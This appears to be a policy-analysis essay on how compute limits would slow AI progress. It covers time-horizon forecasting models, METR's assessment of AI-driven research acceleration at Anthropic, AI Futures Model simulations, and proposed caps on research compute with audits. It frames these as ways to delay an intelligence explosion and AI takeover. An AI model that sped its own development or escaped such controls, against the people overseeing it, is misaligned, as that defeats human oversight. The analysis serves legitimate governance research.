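Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion all at once, because they prefer to see the returns on one step before funding the next. Longer lead times delay those returns. On the existing trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Edelman and Ho put it at about 2035, which implies average growth of roughly 1.5-fold a year.

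This estimate is rough. A trillion dollars is a little under two tenfold steps from $15 billion, so adding a year for each step would move the date only to about 2032. The rest of the delay comes from letting the waits accumulate. Elsewhere the essay puts the increase per tenfold step at eight months, possibly only four. Some projects also move much faster than the table suggests. For example, xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

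*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress from the AI Futures Project. It projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. Better chips would contribute a factor of 1.35 to this annual growth, and higher production a factor of 1.65. The leading company's share of the stock would also grow 1.5-fold a year, so its own compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year.

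Neither source of growth can last at that rate. Dean expected a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips, to slow production growth to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If chips kept improving at the same pace, the computing power produced each year would then grow about 1.7-fold. If the leading company had 20% of the world's compute and its share kept growing 1.5-fold a year, it would own all of it within four years.

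Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* revises these projections downward. It puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and 370 gigawatts by 2031. Annual growth slows from 3.4-fold historically to about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a limited supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The forecast projects about 700 of these machines by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, they could produce chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts of data centres between 2026 and 2031, which is close to the projected total.

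Growth in gigawatts understates growth in compute because newer chips do more work with the same power. Dean expected the power needed per H100-equivalent to fall from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 0.55 in 2027, a 1.24-fold improvement in efficiency each year. If that continued, 1.25-fold annual growth in gigawatts would mean about 1.55-fold annual growth in compute.

These bends change how large a policy's effect appears. On the Europe 2031 figures, a two-year stop would leave capacity at about a fifth of its baseline if it began at today's growth rate, but at nearly two-thirds if it began at the 2031 rate.

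### Why capability might grow in proportion to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which Whitfill, Snodin and Becker published in November 2025, gives a simple rule for turning a compute path into a capability forecast. If compute growth halves, growth in AI's time horizon halves as well. They derived it from two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) · E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon. C is the compute used to train the model, and A is a multiplier for the quality of the methods, so A·C is effective compute. F is whatever function relates effective compute to the time horizon. E is the compute researchers use for experiments.

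In the second equation, which comes from the economics of research, more experiments speed up progress in methods, and λ measures by how much. If β is positive, each further percentage improvement gets harder as methods improve, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

Write g(Y) for the logarithmic growth rate of Y, and likewise for the other quantities. The first equation then gives

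g(Y) = ε · (g(C) + g(A))

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon grows when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that g(A) is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate. If methods improve too fast, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows. If methods improve too slowly, the ratio rises and progress speeds up. Progress therefore settles at the rate where the top and bottom of the ratio grow equally fast:

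g(A) = (λ/β) · g(E)

Putting this into the equation for Y gives

g(Y) = ε · (g(C) + (λ/β) · g(E))

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's total research compute, R = C + E. All three quantities grow at the same rate, so

g(Y) = ε · (1 + λ/β) · g(R)

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If λ/β was also constant, ε must have been constant too. F is then a power law, so every doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If that remains true, the growth rate of the time horizon will be a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute.

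The paper puts ε at about 0.454 and takes an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, doubling only the training compute would lengthen the time horizon by 37%, and doubling all research compute would lengthen it by about 85% once methods had improved in response.

The long-run rule can underestimate progress when compute stops growing, because methods keep improving for a while. Suppose β is 1 and methods had been improving 3.5-fold a year. The second equation then implies that methods improve another 3.5-fold over two years of level compute, compared with twelvefold on the old trend and no improvement under the long-run rule. The time horizon would grow by 77% in those two years, whereas it would have grown elevenfold with a seven-month doubling time.

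The equations also apply to a rule that limits only the largest training runs. If C stops growing and E grows as before, the time horizon grows at 0.95/1.95, or about half, of its former rate. Growth could be faster than this if developers moved the compute they could no longer use for training into experiments.

### The evidence from Llama and Qwen

To test whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in training compute but not in method. They used two openly available model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. For most comparisons, they estimated time horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

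They fitted the same slope to all 30 resulting data points, with a separate starting level for each pairing of a model family and a benchmark. This slope explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for the different starting levels (a shared-slope R² of 0.906).

The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with too little text to make the best use of its compute. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute an efficient training run would need to reach the same prediction error. This raised the R² to 0.949. A curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better, at 0.972.

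The fits are good across roughly four orders of magnitude of compute, but they come from only two model families, and the paper does not treat them as decisive. They also test only the first equation. Comparing models within a family cannot show how much experimental compute contributes to better methods, because every model in the family uses the same methods.

The historical trends don't settle this either. Developers' budgets grew throughout the period and paid for staff as well as chips. If staff contributed part of the progress, the time horizon would still have grown smoothly alongside compute, but a limit on compute alone would have less effect than the rule predicts.

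Whitfill and colleagues consider this in an appendix, where they add human researchers to the second equation. OpenAI's staff had been growing about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45%, slightly less than the 50% in the main version. They argue that the main version is accurate if hiring slows together with compute, which is plausible because the same investment pays for both. That assumption is reasonable when investors lose confidence, but less so under a legal limit on chips, which leaves the money available and gives developers a reason to spend more of it on people.

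It is uncertain how much capability growth comes from compute and how much from better methods. The paper's central estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3.5-fold a year, closely matches earlier work, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

### From growth rates to dates

Whitfill and colleagues applied their rule to OpenAI's spending plans. They estimated its past research compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and took projected spending up to 2030 from a press report. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these plans, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. For the years after 2030, they assumed that growth would continue at the rate of the plan's final year.

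AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029 if the old trend continued, and in 2033 under the spending plan. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later under the plan than on the old trend. With the diminishing-returns curve, the delays are longer. AI would reach 50% reliability on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two. The scenario is mainly illustrative, according to the paper.

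In a simpler example of how the delays arise, an AI has a two-hour time horizon and the target is one working month, or about 167 hours. The target is about 83 times as long, which is 6.4 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, reaching it takes about 45 months.

If compute growth halves now, it falls from fourfold a year to twofold, because growth rates here are logarithmic. The capability doubling time then rises from seven months to fourteen, and the AI reaches the target after about 90 months. If capability growth instead falls by 45%, as in the version with researchers, the AI takes about 81 months.

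If the slowdown starts two years later, the AI first completes 3.4 doublings at the old pace. The remaining three doublings take 42 months, so it reaches the target after about 66 months, a delay of 21 months instead of 45.

The same slowdown causes a longer delay when the target requires higher reliability. If the 80% time horizon is a fifth of the 50% one, it must double another 2.3 times to reach the target, and all of these doublings come after growth has slowed. The delay then grows from 21 months to 37. The seven-year delay in the OpenAI forecast is long for the same reason.

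### Which trend to start from

These examples use the seven-month doubling time from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR study that introduced the measure. That study suggested that growth might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trends using more tasks, including twice as many as before that take people eight hours or longer. The table's last two columns apply the new doubling times to the example.

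| Period measured | Doubling time | Time for 6.4 doublings | Time if growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 41 months | 82 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 28 months | 55 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 19 months | 37 months |

The choice of tasks affects the trend. With its older tasks, METR had measured doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Estimates for individual models are even less certain. The estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, was 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729 minutes.

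*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in a forecast's starting point is about 1.2 doublings, so it would move the forecast date by about eight months at a seven-month doubling time and by about 17 months if compute growth halved.

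Equal multiples of the time horizon also may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks of about two minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models' time horizons passed through this easier range between GPT-4, at under four minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, at about an hour. This may explain some of the recent acceleration in time horizons. If so, forecasts that extend the acceleration to much longer tasks will overestimate progress.

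Other measures suggest that at least part of the acceleration was real. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four capability measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions.

The acceleration is a problem for the proportional rule. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* points out that time horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025 without a matching increase in the growth of compute costs. After two years, a time horizon that doubles every 3.5 months is about ten times as long as one that doubles every seven. The post attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and concludes that capability depends less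 on compute than people had believed.

But the effect may be temporary. Developers had been using only a small fraction of their training compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that fraction quickly without increasing the total as fast. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, its compute can grow only as fast as the total. The post's author expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. If this is right, the proportional rule would fail while developers adopted a new method and could work again afterwards.

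### Benchmarks and real work

By November 2026, many of the original tasks had become too easy for the strongest models. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

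In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours on METR's tasks. For newer models, forecasters often rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A gain of about five points on the index has corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

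Estimates based on work inside AI companies are much lower. Naam estimates 80% time horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and says OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. The 16-minute estimate already includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Part of the remaining gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, while a company's own researchers already know the code and may need only a tenth of the time.

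OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents completed a growing share of research tasks on their own between March and October. The share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These figures don't isolate the improvement in the models, because researchers may have given the agents different kinds of work as the models improved.

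The proportional rule uses growth rates, so a constant gap between benchmarks and real work would shift the dates without changing the rule. If agents' time horizon on real work is one-tenth of their benchmark horizon, reaching a given horizon on real work takes 3.3 more doublings, or 23 months at the seven-month pace and 47 months if growth halves. But if the gap keeps growing, as Naam argues, a rule fitted to benchmarks will predict dates for real work that are too early, with or without a compute limit.

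### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude the possibility that AI speeds up its own development without a matching increase in compute. In their second equation, only experimental compute produces better methods. They say the forecast holds only while compute is the main constraint. The AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI research, does include work done by AI.

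METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, provides the most detailed evidence so far on this assumption. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, covers the main findings at length.

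The figure of two is based partly on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic earlier estimated 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

The result depends on how analysts treat the data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. One explanation for the lower figure is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its later progress look faster. Anthropic's models may also be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

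OpenAI's data show a smaller change. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher. At five points per doubling, these rates imply doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months. The second almost exactly matches the 131-day doubling time in METR's trend since 2023.

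#### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 (by its rough estimate, 80%) to AI, which mainly assisted researchers and did not replace them. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

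That does not entirely rule out compute. METR's statement concerned training compute, and experimental compute matters almost as much in the proportional model, but it would have had to grow implausibly fast. If training compute kept growing 3.5-fold a year, experimental compute would have to grow about 46-fold a year to double the growth of the time horizon on its own. Even to multiply that growth by 1.3, METR's low figure, it would have to grow more than sevenfold a year. Explaining the acceleration with the proportional model therefore requires another input, such as a better method or the work of AI itself.

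Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other ordinary inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. They did not determine how much came from AI. Spending covers staff, data and the use of AI agents as well as training compute, so their finding can be consistent with METR's statement about training compute.

Employees' estimates of their productivity are of little help. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, someone who writes code twelve times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

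The public evidence that Anthropic has sped up is stronger than the public evidence about why. Outsiders cannot check the cause because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

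#### What this means for a compute limit

Suppose AI assistance has shortened the doubling time from seven months to 3.5, so that half the growth now comes from AI's contribution. The 6.4 doublings then take about 22 months. If all of this growth still depends on compute, halving compute growth lengthens the wait to 45 months. If AI's contribution instead continues unchanged, total growth falls by a quarter, which raises the doubling time to 4.7 months and the wait to 30 months. The same rule therefore delays the milestone by 22 months in the first case and by about seven in the second.

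The model version with human researchers gives a result between these extremes. With research compute growing 3.5-fold a year and staff 1.6-fold, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 42%, close to the paper's rounded figure. If AI assistance made the effective research workforce grow threefold a year instead, the reduction would be about 35%. This calculation assumes more labour can partly make up for fewer experiments. A compute limit would have a larger effect if researchers, human or AI, had good ideas but too few chips to test them.

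METR found no clear evidence that such a shortage would stop progress at Anthropic within twelve months, though it was not confident about this. Anthropic's compute was still growing, so the finding is only weak evidence about what would happen if a law stopped that growth.

AI agents also need chips. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. They therefore regard agents as a partial substitute for other uses of compute. But the question covered only three months, so the survey is not evidence of how long the substitution would work under a lasting limit.

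How a limit affects AI's contribution therefore depends on what developers cut. Dean expected the leading company in 2027 to use only 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. If such a company lost a quarter of its compute and took the whole cut from experiments, it could keep all its AI researchers running, but their experiments would have less than a third of the compute they had before.

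## Simulated limits on the compute used for AI research

A government that wants to slow AI progress could limit the share of a company's compute that goes into developing more capable models, leaving the rest for serving customers, without limiting how many chips the company owns. Several 2026 proposals would do this. No government has tried such a rule, so estimates of its effect come from simulations, mostly with the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project built after publishing *AI 2027*. The proportional rule in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* is of little use for these estimates because it excludes AI that speeds up its own development, and most of the proposals are meant for a time when AI does much of the research.

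### How the AI Futures Model works

The main milestones in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) include an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff, and a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human researcher in research taste. Research taste is the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A company with a superhuman AI researcher no longer needs human researchers. The takeoff period runs from the automated coder to AI that equals or outperforms the best specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work.

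The model moves forward in small steps of time. At each step it combines human programmers and AI agents into one quantity of coding labour. Coding labour, compute for experiments and research taste together determine research effort, R. Research effort improves methods, but with diminishing returns. Leaving out constants,

g(A) = R / A^β

with A for the quality of the methods and β for the strength of diminishing returns, as in the previous section. Better methods and more training compute produce more capable AI. That AI then writes more code and chooses better experiments, which raises R in the next step.

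Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is larger. Suppose β is 1 and the methods double in quality. Each further percentage improvement then takes twice the effort. If AI trained with the better methods raises R 2.5-fold, methods improve 25% faster than before. If it raises R only 1.5-fold, they improve 25% more slowly. In the model, extra coding labour eventually adds little because the company runs short of compute for experiments. The fastest simulated takeoffs come from better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment.

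In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added a simulation of the leading company's training run. Earlier versions of the model ignored the time a company needs to retrain its AI models with new methods. Now a better method helps only after the company has used compute to train with it. This change slows takeoff somewhat and makes it possible to simulate rules that take away training compute. The model still omits data shortages and the automation of chip design and production. Its forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they can serve as a baseline for measuring a policy's effects.

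Only some of the model's parameter values rest on data, and its makers call the rest intuitive guesses.

| Input | Basis | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Recent growth in capability | Benchmark scores | Measured |
| Past compute and staff of AI companies | Rough outside estimates | Partly measured |
| Speed-up that AI gives programmers | A trial and staff surveys that disagree | Partly measured |
| Effect of experiment compute on research effort | A poll of AI researchers | Judged |
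| How fast AI's research taste improves | Guesses, some of them adjusted after an unpublished evaluation | Judged |
| Capability gained from published safety research | An assumption in the policy simulations | Judged |

For example, changing the assumed current speed-up in programming can move a forecast by 20 months. One forecaster's central settings are a twofold speed-up now and a twentyfold speed-up when the automated coder is reached, with the part above one doubling every five months. That part must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in April 2026, and starting from that figure cuts the wait to 13 months. A METR study measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, and starting from 1.2 lengthens the wait to 33 months. METR thinks its measurement is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

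### The November 2026 forecast

METR's report on Anthropic tested the model's August forecasts within three months. METR roughly estimated that AI caused four-fifths of a twofold acceleration, which implies that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even under the project's most aggressive parameters, the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

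They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures is February 2027. The date moves later if the futures must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. After weighing these results, all the update's authors expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

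The filtered result is uncertain because it relies on a small, unusual fraction of the model's simulated futures, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the rest were wrong. METR's estimate of the total acceleration is also uncertain. At its low figure of 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2.

Changes to the model's structure have moved the forecasts as much as news has. In December 2025, the project's revisions moved its median date for full automation of coding three to five years later, more because of better modelling than new evidence. The simulated delay from a policy also depends on the model's structure.

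A separate economic analysis in September was more cautious. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated that progress would keep accelerating without growth in compute or human labour only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9% per point, and rising. At the index's August pace of about 15 points a year, 9% per point compounds to a 3.6-fold gain in research productivity each year, and 15% to an eightfold gain.

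If a policy freezes compute, progress gradually slows below the threshold, but above it progress can keep accelerating on the chips that companies already have, at least until some other input runs short.

### A tenfold cut in research compute

A cut in compute is harder to simulate than a freeze, because the equations in the previous section multiply training compute by the quality of methods. If the modeller divides training compute by ten, capability drops at once, although the company still has its trained models. If the modeller leaves past training compute unchanged, every new method improves all of it without any further compute, and the cut seems to have too little effect.

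In July 2026, a modified version of the AI Futures Model avoided both errors by letting capability accumulate. Write Q for the effective compute built up in the best model and T for the training compute the company spends each year. Then

dQ/dt = T·A, so g(Q) = T·A / Q

Suppose two companies have stopped expanding, and one has also lost nine-tenths of its compute for training, experiments and AI researchers. Let N be the factor by which the smaller company is slower at a given capability. It reaches that capability later but has used less compute by then, so its methods must be better than the other company's were at the same capability. Let a be the factor by which they are better.

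Its training compute is a tenth as large and its methods are a times as good, so N = 10/a. Over time, capability and methods settle at the same growth rate. The smaller company's methods improve more slowly because its research effort is lower by some factor m, and because it has already used up more of the easy ideas. So N = m·a^β as well. Eliminating a gives

N = (m · 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

If the cut reduces research effort 2.5-fold and β is 1, then N is 5 and a is 2, so the company goes through takeoff at a fifth of the speed and needs methods twice as good to reach each level. The slowdown is only 2.5-fold if improvements barely get harder (β near 0), and it approaches the full factor of ten if they get harder very quickly.

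The simulations gave a median slowdown of about sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. When the cut came two years before the automated coder arrives, the slowdown was about fivefold. Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast methods are improving now, which outsiders do not know well. These figures compare a cut with a freeze, and the slowdown would be larger against a baseline in which compute keeps growing.

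Freezing compute without cutting it takes longer to have an effect. In an earlier run with one forecaster's settings, the automated coder arrived in 2030 if compute kept growing. Stopping the growth of training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 delayed it until 2039. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 delayed it only until March 2031, because the automated coder was already close and little growth remained to be prevented. The 2029 freeze still increased the time between the automated coder and superintelligence from 1.3 years to four.

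### Rules on how companies divide their compute

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed requiring AI companies to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The simulation starts the rule when the automated coder arrives. It also assumes that safety research contributes as much to capability as another 5% of compute would, so it treats capability work as having 10% in total.

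Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since many experiments serve both. The proposal therefore requires companies to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. If a company used this compute to improve its models, it would pay for the research, but its competitors would benefit too. Companies would also have to agree not to train on data from customers' use of their models, since the customer share could otherwise contribute to capability research.

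Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping capability work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the rapid phase of takeoff, by about a year. In their example of a company's present compute budget, 64% goes to capability research, 19% to customers and 4% to other research. They count as capability work anything that improves capability, including safety research that does so and the use of AI agents inside the company.

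The growth figures from the previous section help explain the year. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute 4.3-fold, but total compute can keep growing under the cap. The leading company's compute was projected to grow about 3.4-fold a year, so 15% of the larger total would equal the original 64% after about 14 months. Research compute would then grow at its old rate, 14 months late, much as it would after a temporary stop. If total compute grew only 2.2-fold a year, the delay would be about 22 months.

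Larsen and Dean call their figure a rough estimate and say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable, such as the international agreement in the project's *AI 2040* scenario. Foreign competition would probably limit the delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American ones halted, so it expects rules in the United States alone to provide a delay of at most a year or so.

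Before any cap took effect, the companies would have to show how they use their compute. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log and classify every job on its chips, publish the totals and have an independent auditor check them. Without such records, a company could hide capability work or report it as something else. Idle chips must also be counted, because they make up 7% of compute in the example budget.

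### Time gained early and time gained late

The AI Futures Project also simulated a rule that did not limit compute. Companies could use an AI model to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, but they could still train and sell newer models. Progress was faster under this rule than under the minimum shares at low capability, and slower at high capability.

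To see why, suppose takeoff consists of six equal steps in capability, total compute stays level, and each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research. A share cap halves the speed of research throughout. Under the nine-month rule, researchers start with AI that is already old enough to use, but must wait nine months before using each new generation. The table gives the months each step takes.

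| Step | No rule | Share cap | Nine-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Total | 15.75 | 31.5 | 28.75 |

The two rules lengthen takeoff by similar amounts, 15.75 and 13 months. But half of the share cap's delay comes in the first step, when research is slowest, so doubling the step's duration adds the most months. The nine-month rule adds nothing to that step but has more effect later, when nine months covers several generations of AI. The last three steps take 1.75 months without a rule, 3.5 under the share cap and 8.25 under the nine-month rule.

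The nine-month rule also has little downside if AI never speeds up research much, so people who doubt that takeoff will be fast have less reason to oppose it. But the rule could be hard to enforce, because auditors would have to decide which uses of AI count as assisting research.

The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late in takeoff, when progress is more dangerous and AI is capable enough to help with safety research. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof similarly argues against pauses because they may use up the available time before the critical capabilities arrive, and proposes layered restrictions on research compute instead. Slowing progress early, while capabilities are low, can also help if companies cannot yet protect their models from theft, because it leaves competitors less to steal.

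The balance also depends on when the limits start. According to the AI Futures Project, share limits that start early mostly delay the automated coder, and they lengthen takeoff less than limits that start later. But a government that waits for the automated coder may act too late, because people could disagree for months about whether it had arrived.

The project would prefer to limit risk directly if competent assessors were available. Outside experts would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a maximum. Such a limit could slow progress most when the danger was greatest. But it would depend heavily on the experts' judgement, and a government could use it to punish a company it disliked.

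### What researchers could discover under a cap

These simulations treat better methods as a quantity that grows with research effort. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) looks at individual discoveries instead. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 improvements used in the initial large-scale training of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett then used the paper that introduced each improvement to estimate the total operations used in the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

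The compute requirements vary widely. Developing the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, took one machine with eight chips from 2016. Developing ZeRO, a way of spreading training over many chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s but a negligible number of operations. A quarter of the 36 discoveries needed negligible operations because they made an existing calculation more efficient without changing its result, so a short test was enough to check them.

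Barnett then asked how many of the discoveries would have fit under various compute caps. Limiting total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting hardware to eight H100s. Both caps are far below the resources of today's AI companies, and Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

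The compute that discoveries require is rising, though. Among discoveries that needed more than negligible operations, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware requirements grew about 2.1-fold a year. If these trends continue, the median discovery of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations. A cap at that level might slow progress, and it would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train leading models in 2025.

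The published figures could be too low or too high. They leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so each discovery took more compute than they show. But researchers working under a cap would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. The list also covers only open models and excludes reinforcement learning, which has since taken a larger share of training.

Counting discoveries equally may be the larger problem. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances, ran some small tests, and found that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A cap that ruled out half of the discoveries on Barnett's list could therefore have removed much more than half of the benefit.

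Barnett's result is also consistent with the estimated effect of a 15% cap. Under the cap, a company with a million H100-equivalents would still have 150,000 for capability research, enough for 150 projects of the median size expected in 2028. Before the cap, it could use 64% of its compute for this research and run 640 such projects. With the cap, the company could make almost any single discovery, but it would test fewer ideas at once.

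### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

A company under a cap may have millions of AI researchers and too little compute to test their ideas. How far they could make up for the missing experiments is the main dispute about all of these estimates. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains it with a formula that economists use for factories:

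Y = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research effort, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, each set to 1 today. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, and even unlimited labour cannot raise research effort above a ceiling. That ceiling is 2 times today's level if ρ is −1, 32 times if ρ is −0.2 and about 1,000 times if ρ is −0.1. If ρ is zero or higher, there is no ceiling.

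The formula also shows what happens when a rule cuts experiment compute tenfold and leaves labour unchanged.

| How the inputs combine | Fall in research effort, labour as today | Fall in research effort, 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Complements (ρ = −0.2) | 3.6-fold | 6.8-fold |
| Neutral (ρ = 0) | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Substitutes (ρ = 0.61) | 2.2-fold | about 2% |

The three cases give fairly similar results with today's labour. With a thousand times as much labour, the cut in compute either eliminates most of the company's research effort or makes almost no difference, depending on the case. We can therefore learn little from present-day research about how a cap would affect research during takeoff.

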